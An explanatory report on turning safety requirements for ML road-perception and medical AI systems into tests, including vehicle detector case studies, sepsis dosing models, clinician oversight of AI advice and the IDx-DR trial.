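In the aircraft example, every missed sign counts as a failure, even if the pilot has seen the sign and is already braking. The pilot's help enters the calculation only through the mild severity class. For a car that drives itself, engineers can calculate more directly how often an error does damage. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, do this for motorway driving. MTBF stands for "mean time between failures", and a failure here is a collision. Their basic formula multiplies two quantities:

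λ(collision) = λ(error) · P(dangerous situation)

Many perception errors cause no harm. If the car falsely detects an object in the next lane, it may not react at all, and if it misses the vehicle in front while that vehicle is pulling away, the error has no consequence. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the car's safety decision, by triggering an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. They call it severe if it could also lead to a collision with serious or fatal injuries.

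Drone recordings of German motorways were used to estimate how often driving situations are dangerous. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle in front was braking or if the car would reach it within 5 seconds. Situations were dangerous 31% of the time at speeds of 80 to 100 km/h, 18% at 100 to 130 km/h, and 12% above that. Weighted by how much time cars spend at each speed, the average is about 20%. One severe error in five would therefore cause a collision, so the acceptable rate of severe errors is five times the acceptable rate of collisions.

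To average a million hours between accidents with severe or fatal injuries, an automated car may make at most 5 severe errors per million hours. For comparison, German accident statistics for 2019 show one such accident per 130,000 hours of motorway driving.

Like Pai, Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of this calculation, but they first checked whether false alarms mattered. In their traffic data, a false alarm has noticeable consequences only if it lasts more than a second and keeps the car braking hard. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm leads to a serious collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

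Oboril and colleagues then tried the model on an academic object detector that uses laser scans. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The model treats each frame as a new situation, so this counts as 17 errors, or about 12 per hour. Multiplying that rate by the share of dangerous situations gives one serious collision every 0.4 hours. If the three misses counted as three errors, the figure would be about 2.3 hours, almost six times as long. Oboril and colleagues say the model still has to take the duration of errors into account.

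Neither figure is a reliable estimate for real cars. The detector had a recall of only about 90% and was used alone, and the recordings were not from motorways, because no public motorway dataset was large enough. Oboril and colleagues also assumed that the overlooked vehicle was stationary when they judged which misses were severe, but they took the share of dangerous situations from moving traffic.

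The two derivations lead to very different limits for a single image. The laser recordings contain five frames per second, so 5 severe errors per million hours means about one bad frame in 3.6 billion, while Pai's network may fail on one image in ten. The car has a stricter target, and only severe errors count towards it, but most of the gap comes from opposite assumptions about time. Oboril and colleagues assume that a single bad frame in a dangerous situation is enough to cause a collision and that the next frame cannot correct it, whereas in Pai's formula the other images correct nearly every miss.

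*The missing link* avoids both assumptions by applying the requirement to the sequence itself. Engineers first determine which patterns of misses would make the car do something dangerous in a given scenario. For a car waiting to turn left, this might be failing to see an oncoming vehicle for long enough to start the turn. A pattern can be as specific as "missed a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames", and harmless misses do not count towards it. The engineers then limit how often each pattern may occur, separately for each condition that affects perception, and combine these limits with how often the conditions arise. For the no-entry signs, this would mean one limit for signs against the light and another for the rest, so that good results on 99 easy signs could no longer make up for missing a difficult one. The method only works for conditions that someone has thought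 of, so misses on faded signs would still go unnoticed if nobody had listed fading.

A single condition, such as rain, can also cause problems that look unrelated. Oboril and colleagues treat perception errors and dangerous situations as independent, but heavy rain could plausibly cause both by blinding the sensors and making the traffic ahead brake. In a similar example from Werling and colleagues, rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. An engineer who models detection and braking distances separately may underestimate the risk.

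The same problem arises when a manufacturer adds sensors to relax the limit on each of them. Werling and colleagues describe a car with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, which brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, the sensors miss none, one and two respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake for about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Testing the complete car to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. Werling and colleagues assume it only for a first analysis, and justify it by the different physical principles on which the three sensors work. But suppose two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian in one case out of 10,000, perhaps because of thick spray from a lorry. The car then fails about ten times as often as calculated,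 and a test with 1,000 pedestrians has a 90% chance of including no such case.

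## What happens when road-perception requirements are tested?

Engineers can also derive a detector's requirements from a statement of how the car should behave, rather than from a failure rate. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) start from a requirement on a self-driving car called Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." The team, from Bosch and the University of York, derived requirements for the car's pedestrian detector and the detector's data, then checked a public dataset and a trained network against them. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, so the network's scores are mostly of historical interest, but the obstacles to testing have changed much less.

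### From the crossing to 50 metres

The car drives on British roads in daylight and changing weather, at up to 60 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen takes 30 images per second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian. In other conditions, such as darkness, the car must hand over to a driver or enter a fail-safe mode. The team assumed that people cross only at the crossing and that anyone within 1 metre of it wants to cross.

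These assumptions led to three performance requirements. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to the crossing. It must not miss any pedestrian in more than 1 in 5 images, and it must place each one within 50 cm of their actual position.

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a car needs about 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h, assuming that it brakes comfortably on a damp road and loses 20 km/h every second. But at that rate the car stops in 3 seconds and, averaging 30 km/h, covers only 25 metres. The other 25 metres must be reaction time and margin, which they do not break down. That distance takes 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, or 45 images, which seems a reasonable allowance for recognising a person and applying the brakes. However, a car that lost only 10 km/h per second would need the whole 50 metres for braking, leaving no time for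 detection. Testers need to know how much of the distance is for braking to work out how late a detection may come.

The requirement tolerates some misses because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and because the next component ignores changes that last only one image. This justifies accepting single misses, but it would also justify a limit of 1 in 4 or 1 in 10. The requirement also has no probability attached, so missing one pedestrian twice in five images would violate it. The team justifies the 50 cm only with its assessment that this leaves a sufficient safety margin.

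### Requirements on the data

The detector must also perform as required in every situation within its operating domain, even with defined failures such as a worn camera. To make this achievable, the team wrote 14 requirements on the training and test data, grouped under the four properties that AMLAS also uses. The team then examined JAAD, a public collection of videos from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe.

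| Property | What the data must contain | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Types of crossing found on British roads | No British locations and no pelican crossings, which have push-button lights |
| Relevance | Types of pedestrian who use British crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no disabled people and no umbrellas |
| Completeness | A sufficient range of weather and light | Rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
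| Completeness | A sufficient range of distances | Most pedestrians very close to the car |
| Completeness | The effects of known failures | None |
| Accuracy | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |
| Balance | No under-represented class or feature | Too little information about the numbers, and no control over them |

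The gap in distances matters most, because the car has to decide at 50 metres and most people in the data are much closer. The team could add umbrellas or fog to existing images, but new recordings on British roads would be better evidence.

Two requirements passed, both about the camera, but one of these verdicts looks generous. The team wanted similar cameras because lenses differ in distortion and colour errors, but passed the dataset because its resolution was compatible. They later mention that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras, which are not typical of self-driving cars.

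All five completeness requirements contain the word "sufficient", so reviewers could disagree about any of them. The missing fog is a clear failure only because the operating domain explicitly includes fog. The 10% limit on the boxes is numerical, but the team does not connect it to the 50 cm figure. If the car estimated distance from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would place a person at 50 metres about 4.5 metres too close. This car has a stereo camera, which can measure distance in other ways, but to justify the 10% limit, the team would have to explain how it does so.

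### A miss rate with no limit

Testers scored the network itself by its *log-average miss rate*. A detector attaches a confidence value to every box, and developers choose a threshold below which the car ignores boxes. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but lets through more false detections. The log-average miss rate summarises this trade-off as the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-detection rates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false detections per image.

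Lower scores are better in this test. The network scored 29.03% for all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. It did much better on pedestrians between 100 and 400 pixels tall, scoring about 8% when nothing hid them. When something hid more than three quarters of a small pedestrian, the score rose to 62.18%.

The people who appear small in the image are probably the relevant ones. If the car camera's 1,280-pixel-wide image spans 50 degrees, an adult 50 metres away is about 48 pixels tall. A child would be about 33 pixels tall, which is too small to be included in this evaluation.

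None of these scores can be compared with the rule of 1 miss in 5 images. The car would use one threshold, whereas the score averages over nine. Even the strictest of the nine allows a false detection every 3 seconds at 30 images per second. The score also treats each image separately, but the rule applies to sequences. The team had set no limit for the score, so 29.03% can't be judged a pass or a fail.

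The team did not test the remaining requirements. JAAD's labels track each person from image to image, so they could support a test of the 1-in-5 rule, but the team had no software pipeline to run it. The team reports no result for the 50 cm requirement. It also had no images from worn cameras, and it considered five filming locations too few to judge the whole operating domain.

### The same requirements in a simulator

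*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapted these requirements two years later and tested them on a much easier problem. SMIRK is an emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator, on a country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When a radar detects an object that the car will hit within 4 seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

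The SMIRK team made the 1-in-5 rule testable by adding a probability. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. The results below come from a verification set of 208,884 images kept separate from development.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
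| Share missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts the team's conclusion that SMIRK met all the requirements. The written rule allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the test used a limit of 3%. SMIRK needs the anomaly detector to bring false detections under their limit, but with the detector it breaks the written rule on sequences, so neither version meets every requirement on these data. The safety case contains both the requirement and the test criterion, so readers can find the discrepancy by comparing them.

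The first row has a less serious problem. The team divided the number of detected pedestrians by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. It would have failed if more than 7% of the images had no pedestrian.

The position requirement gave no trouble, at least in a simulator. The largest error was 12.8 cm, far below the limit of 50 cm.

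The anomaly detector also increased missed detections far more for men than for women. Without it, the network missed men in 54 images and women in 74, out of more than 67,000 images of each. With it, the system missed men in 2,600 images and women in 87. The development team's test data had shown no such difference, which is a good reason to test on separate data. One of SMIRK's robustness requirements is to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", but the requirements don't define how large a difference would violate it. The team's log of known weaknesses lists hidden pedestrians, distant children and poor anomaly detection at close range, but not the difference between men and women.

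The team also ran the complete system in 25 encounters with a pedestrian. The car began braking at the first possible moment every time but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres from a car travelling at 16 metres per second and ran towards it. The car had barely slowed at impact, yet it met its requirement to begin emergency braking when a collision was imminent. A better detector could not have prevented this collision, because the pedestrian appeared too close to the car.

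### One score for three requirements

In January 2025, BSI published Hawkins's worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, a stop-sign detector with three system requirements. The first is that the detector must find stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of a sign. The second limits false detections, and the third is that the detector must place detected signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

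The 95% requirement is an average over images. As with the no-entry signs, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty in every image that shows that sign.

The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such images. But the 99% could also refer to the detector's confidence, in which case a detector could report a nonexistent sign in every image with 98% confidence and still comply. A tester who used the second reading would pass a car that constantly brakes for nonexistent signs. Writing "a false detection in at most 1% of images without a stop sign" would remove the ambiguity.

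Hawkins then replaces all three with the single requirement that the ML component's *mean average precision* (mAP) for stop signs be at least 0.90. Calculating mAP takes several steps.

1. For each box, testers divide the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. The result, the *intersection over union* (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen value, often 0.5.
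2. They sort all detections by confidence and lower the threshold step by step. At each step they calculate recall, the share of real signs found, and precision, the share of detections that are correct.
3. They plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision.
4. They take the mean of several such areas, usually over all classes of object, and sometimes over several IoU values as well.

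Hawkins does not specify an IoU value or what the mean covers. The mean should not cover all 43 sign classes in the data, because a detector that never found a stop sign could then pass by averaging 0.93 on the other 42. The choice of IoU matters even for stop signs alone. Suppose a detector finds every stop sign without a false detection, and each of its boxes has an IoU of 0.82. If the test requires an IoU of 0.5, the detector scores 1.0 and passes. Many testers instead average the score over ten required IoU values from 0.50 to 0.95. The detector's boxes meet only seven of these, so it scores 0.7 and fails.

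Even with a fixed IoU of 0.5, a detector can meet the limit of 0.90 and break any of the three system requirements, as these invented cases show:

- A detector finds 910 of 1,000 signs and never reports a false one. Its average precision is 0.91, but it misses 9% of the signs, and the limit is 5%.
- Another finds all 1,000 signs with high confidence. It also reports false signs in 500 of 10,000 empty images, with lower confidence. The false detections come last in the sorted list, so its average precision is 1.0. If the car's threshold is low enough to let them through, it sees a false sign in 5% of empty images, five times the limit on the sensible reading.
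- A third draws every box slightly too large. Through the camera assumed above, a sign 75 cm wide and 80 metres away is about 13 pixels across. A box one pixel larger in each direction has an IoU of 0.86 and counts as correct. But a car that judged distance by the size of the sign would place it almost 6 metres too close, and the limit is 1.2 metres.

Measurements from SMIRK illustrate the first problem. On partly hidden pedestrians in the development team's test data, its network had an average precision of 0.92, above Hawkins's limit. At the threshold chosen for the car, the network missed 22% of these pedestrians. Both figures can be correct because average precision also counts pedestrians found at lower thresholds, which the car does not use.

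Hawkins acknowledges that engineers must understand how the parts of a composite score combine, and must justify the limit of 0.90. For position, the example suggests showing that an IoU that violates the mAP limit also violates the limit in metres. That would show that the mAP limit is not needlessly strict, but a safety argument has to show the converse, that every detector that breaks the limit in metres also fails the mAP test.

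A better approach would be to keep separate limits for misses, false detections and position errors, and to count each at the threshold the car will use. Developers could still use mAP to compare candidate models during training, since they may not have chosen a threshold yet.

### More conditions than images

The detector must reach the same mAP across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One data requirement calls for samples of each viable combination, and the word "viable" excludes some, such as strong glare in dense fog.

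The dataset contains about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or about 1,200 per class. That is fewer than one image per combination, and a fifth of the images are set aside for internal testing. To support a detection rate of 95% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 images without a miss for each combination, so testing every combination separately would take about 102,000 images of stop signs alone.

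Testers usually reduce this number by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. The SMIRK team reduced 2,430 possible encounters to 25 this way. For the stop signs, a pairwise test needs at least 16 combinations, or about 950 images at 59 per combination. It would miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, so testers must still use judgement to add such cases. Hawkins does this for the verification data, with images that combine fog, obscured signs and low light.

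The developers in Hawkins's example also fill gaps with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. They check random samples for relevance and accuracy. This is sensible for training data, but a good test score on artificial rain is evidence about real rain only if someone has shown that the detector makes similar errors on both.

Some of the other data requirements are hard to meet. The signs must be British, but the images come from Germany. The developers remove signs not found in Britain, which still leaves the dataset without the British signs that Germany lacks. The data must also include an equal number of samples for each sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43. The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. This balances the existing classes but does not add the missing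 ones.

### How much fog is 0.5?

The one test result in the stop-sign example concerns fog. The selected detector kept its mAP at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. The test uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends each pixel of an image with a uniform haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) · original pixel + ε · haze colour

At a haze level of ε = 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.5 it keeps half its contrast, and at 1 it is a single solid colour. For each image, the method searches for the haze level at which the network's answer becomes wrong. It starts at 0.5 and repeatedly halves the interval until it has located that level to within 0.002.

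Paterson and colleagues used it to compare six networks that classify speed-limit signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Once the haze level passed about 0.7, the network with the best accuracy on clear images (98.8%) did worse than one that had scored 98.4% on them. Developers who choose a model by its score on clear images may therefore pick the wrong one for fog. The two most accurate networks also assigned a blank image to one class of sign, which was the only reason haze seemed to have almost no effect on that class. A test of that class alone would have shown excellent performance even with no sign visible.

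Testing one haze level does not prove that the network works at every lower level. *DeepCert* also includes a formal method that can prove this for a given image, but only for networks of limited size and type. On 30 images and two of the simplest networks, the formal method found the same critical haze levels as the ordinary test.

Hawkins's requirement lists fog as "none, low, med, high", but the example does not assign haze levels to these words, so a result of 0.5 cannot establish whether the detector meets the requirement for high fog. A rough conversion is possible because contrast in real fog falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, it loses about 91%, far beyond the level at which the detector passed. Real fog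 also hides distant objects more than near ones, while the formula applies the same haze to the whole image.

The fog test was meant to show that the detector spots stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. This comparison requires results from human drivers on the same images, but the example includes only the detector's results.

### Snow, rain and speed

Carmakers publish few measurements that could be used to check requirements like these. Werling and colleagues warn that they gave up some realism in their BMW figures to explain the method clearly. Most published measurements come from universities and safety specialists.

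Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested stop-sign recognition at the safety company Edge Case Research. The miss rate on a German benchmark with 43 classes of sign was 3.33%, and it rose to 32.6% after they added artificial snow to the images. Snow is not among the six conditions in Hawkins's example, so a detector could meet every requirement in that example without being tested in snow.

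Sahu and Carlan then added a monitor that rejects inputs unlike the network's training data. The miss rate in snow fell to 7.9%, but this figure covers only the images the monitor let through. When the monitor rejects an image, the car must find the sign another way or slow down. A requirement on such a detector should therefore also limit how many images the monitor may reject.

When Patel and Jung applied their clear-weather cut-off to data from real rain, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%, exceeding a trial limit of 10%. Yet a common measure of how well the uncertainty values separate correct from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. This measure does not depend on how many detections are wrong, so it did not reflect the increase in wrong detections in rain. The figures come from single scans, and the rain data from only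 24 recorded scenes, so they are weak evidence about rain in general, but they show that a system can exceed the limit without its score getting worse.

Distance had a larger effect. Before any rejection, 34% of nearer detections in one dataset were wrong, compared with 76% of farther ones. In the other dataset, the shares were 19% and 51%. The figures depend on how closely a box must match the car, but a single limit for all distances would still hide much of the difference. *CUBICS* reports a similar problem with a camera-based detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. Estimates for separate situations exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that one overall failure rate had hidden.

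Speed can also matter, though none of Hawkins's conditions include it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), researchers drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person, at 10 and at 25 miles per hour. At 25, the detection failed in a way that made the approach unsafe. Two drives are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to show that a test of stop-sign detection should specify the car's speed.

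## How are medical hazards turned into tests?

To turn a medical hazard into a test, a manufacturer has to find an event it can count, such as a high dose given while a patient's blood pressure is high, or a diseased eye that a screening system missed. A doctor's decision is harder to judge than whether a car stopped in time, which an observer can usually see. Experts may disagree about the right treatment, and a patient who gets worse might have done so anyway.

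### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

ISO/TS 24971-2, the new guide to applying ISO 14971 to ML devices, helps mainly with finding hazards. NSF considers its most valuable part to be a 15-row table. Each row traces a hazard through a sequence of events to a harm and lists possible controls. In an invented example, developers train a skin-cancer model mostly on pale skin. The model labels a melanoma on dark skin as harmless, the doctor trusts it, and the patient starts treatment months late.

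The guide covers five problems that matter for testing.

| Problem | Meaning | What the manufacturer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Too few patients, or unreliable labels | How many patients, and how far the people labelling may disagree |
| Bias | A systematic difference in how the device treats certain people or groups | How large a difference is acceptable |
| Overfitting | A "significant difference" between errors on training and test data | How large "significant" is |
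| Drift | Performance changes after release, for example because the patients change | How large a drop triggers retraining or a return to an earlier version |
| Overtrust | Users accept wrong output without enough checking | How often users may do so |

NSF found that the guide mentions sample sizes, label reliability and thresholds for detecting drift, but develops none of them. According to the guide's introduction, reprinted in Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026), manufacturers should set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence them. These criteria are separate from those for acceptable risk. A device could meet a criterion of finding 90% of tumours and still be too dangerous if it missed the fastest-growing ones.

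### Four hazards in treating sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs start to fail. Doctors treat the resulting drop in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about the best doses. The AI Clinician is a model that recommends doses of both. Its developers trained it on hospital records with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns to choose actions that bring the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and negative if they had died.

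In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to this model. They started from the ways a doctor can give too much or too little of either treatment, and used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous scenarios. The definitions use two measurements, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure (CVP), measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

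| Scenario | Patient | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 times (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 times (54%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 times (37%) |

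Anyone with the patient's record can check whether a decision fits one of these definitions, which is a large step from a hazard such as "wrong dose". The team counted the hazardous decisions at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Clinicians had made 21,489 of them, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer. (The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, or one of the figures may contain a slip.)

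The team then retrained the model, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records matched one of the scenarios. The retrained model recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians had made.

Festor and colleagues found the 30-point penalty by trial and error, as the amount "necessary and sufficient" to change the model's recommendations, so it doesn't reflect how badly each decision harms patients, and it is the same for all four. A penalty also makes the model less likely to recommend a decision but doesn't rule it out. The retrained model still recommended a hazardous decision roughly one in eight times when one of the four was possible. A few lines of ordinary code could block the overdoses in scenarios B and D completely, much as a simple limiter prevents extreme steering. But some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high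 blood pressure, so a doctor would need to be able to override the block.

### What the sepsis comparison tested

The comparison tests a relative requirement, that the model shall recommend hazardous decisions less often than clinicians make them. A model could meet this requirement and still repeat nearly all of the clinicians' mistakes. Because scenario A accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions, a model that treated low blood pressure more often could also reduce the total while giving more fluid overdoses. Festor and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each scenario separately as well. The original model did significantly better than the clinicians in A, B and D, but not in C, which had only 661 cases.

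They acknowledge that doctors have no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, and that CVP is a poor measure of fluid volume. To see whether the choice of threshold mattered, they repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressures and found the same pattern. A relative claim has an advantage here because a badly placed threshold affects both the model's count and the clinicians' count. An absolute limit, such as 1% of decisions, would be easier or harder to meet depending on where the threshold was set.

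But clinicians can see things that the database leaves out. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to be less ill by other measures, so their doctors may have reasonably tolerated the low pressure. The data probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Each of these decisions counts as a clinician's mistake and makes the model look better by comparison.

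A more serious weakness is that the 18,929 hazardous recommendations come from the training data. The team penalised these decisions in the records and then counted how often the retrained model still recommended them in the same records, whereas AMLAS calls for separate verification data. The statistical test also treated the decisions as independent, although many come from the same patient a few hours apart.

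The counts also don't show whether patients would live longer. Nobody gave patients doses based on the models' recommendations, so the team could only estimate the results from what happened after doctors made similar decisions. On this estimate, the original model scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without substantially reducing performance. However, the retrained model's score includes the new penalties and the original's doesn't, so the two can't be compared directly. Scoring both models on survival alone would have been a better check. The team describes its approach as necessary but not sufficient.

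### Do doctors catch bad advice?

The AI Clinician only recommends doses, so a manufacturer could list the doctor's judgement as a risk control. That control would need verification, just as the cut-out in a warming pad does. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to derive constraints on how doctors and diagnostic software work together. Two of these constraints, that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system and must avoid an aversion to algorithms, are too vague to test as they stand.

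Simulation is one way to measure both. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers had written the advice themselves, making it safe for four patients and dangerous for two. They then asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to carry out the advice.

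| Advice | Number of trials | Doctor would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% |
| Safe | 152 | 29% |

The study's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. They would probably have received good guidance if a senior colleague was available. An oversight requirement has to specify whether asking for help counts as stopping the advice.

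Doctors would thus have let through 17% of the unsafe advice, or 13 cases. Given the study's confidence interval, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 25%. A safeguard that fails about once in six demands is still worth having, but it is much less reliable than the invented cut-out in the warming pad, which failed once in 1,000. The doctors probably did better than they would on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers had told the doctors that no one had yet tested the system on current patients. A third of the advice was also dangerous, which would likely have made them suspicious.

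Multiplying the retrained model's 1.9% of hazardous recommendations by this 17% does not show that only 0.3% reach the patient, because it assumes that doctors notice the model's mistakes as easily as the extreme doses in the simulation. In scenario A, clinicians themselves had left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. A doctor who is inclined to wait is unlikely to stop a model that recommends waiting, so review by doctors is weakest against errors the model learned from the records of such doctors.

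The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped matters too. If 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the simulation, then out of 10,000 recommendations they would stop about 166 unsafe ones and about 2,800 safe ones. They would soon learn that most of their objections were unnecessary, and might object less. A test of oversight should therefore set a limit for both rates and include unsafe advice about as rarely as it occurs in practice, although that makes the test much longer.

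Other people in the room can also weaken the safeguard. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, first stopped the dangerous advice, then accepted it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a hospital that relies on juniors to supervise such a system needs seniors on call.

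Manufacturers often hope that explanations will help users spot mistakes. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the system's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look significantly more often at the explanations on it. They didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often either. Hagiwara and colleagues propose measuring whether several explanation methods agree, and treating disagreement as a warning sign. Developers can calculate this agreement, but they need a test with doctors to find out whether displaying a warning leads doctors to stop more bad advice.

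### A limit fixed before the trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for *diabetic retinopathy*, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It tells the staff of an ordinary clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a doctor's interpretation. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine.

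*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images, which three expert readers graded to determine who really had more than mild disease. IDx-DR's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

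The trial measured *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects (one minus the miss rate), and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease.

| Measure | Published endpoint | Correct results | Estimate in the main analysis | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
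| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 | 90.7%, adjusted for deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both endpoints, 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above 82.5%, but for sensitivity only the estimate is above 85%. In the analysis they had specified in advance, they tested whether the results ruled out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The 85% and 82.5% figures were the alternative hypotheses, the performance assumed when calculating how many patients a trial needs.

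The three possible rules for sensitivity lead to different decisions. The system needed to find about 161 of the 198 patients to show a sensitivity above 75% at the trial's confidence level, 169 to have a measured sensitivity above 85%, and about 179 to show a true sensitivity above 85%. It found 173, which was enough for the first two rules but not the third. A reader who sees only "sensitivity 87.2% (>85%)" could easily assume the third rule was applied.

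The sensitivity also depends on how patients with missing results are counted. The system rejected 33 patients' photographs as too poor, and ten of these patients had the disease. The sensitivity excludes these ten, so they are protected only if the clinic retests or refers them, as the label instructs. Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the expert readers. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75% but is below 85%.

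The result also depends on the expert standard. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the experts judged the same images as the software. In the trial, the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that the system's images did not show. The trial's lower figure is therefore much more relevant to patients.

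### Did the 85% come from harm to patients?

The trial report and the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces, explain the endpoints in terms of the expected number of participants and "prespecified regulatory requirements". Neither derives them from a tolerable number of people losing their sight.

A required sensitivity can in principle be derived from the amount of harm considered acceptable. In an invented example, 240 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, and an authority accepts one person per 1,000 losing some sight because the system missed them. If 2% of missed patients lose sight before the next examination, the system may miss 50 of the 240, so a sensitivity of 79% is enough. If 10% do, it may miss only 10 and needs a sensitivity of 96%. The limit depends mostly on how fast the disease progresses and whether patients come back, which are questions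 for medical research and have little to do with the software.

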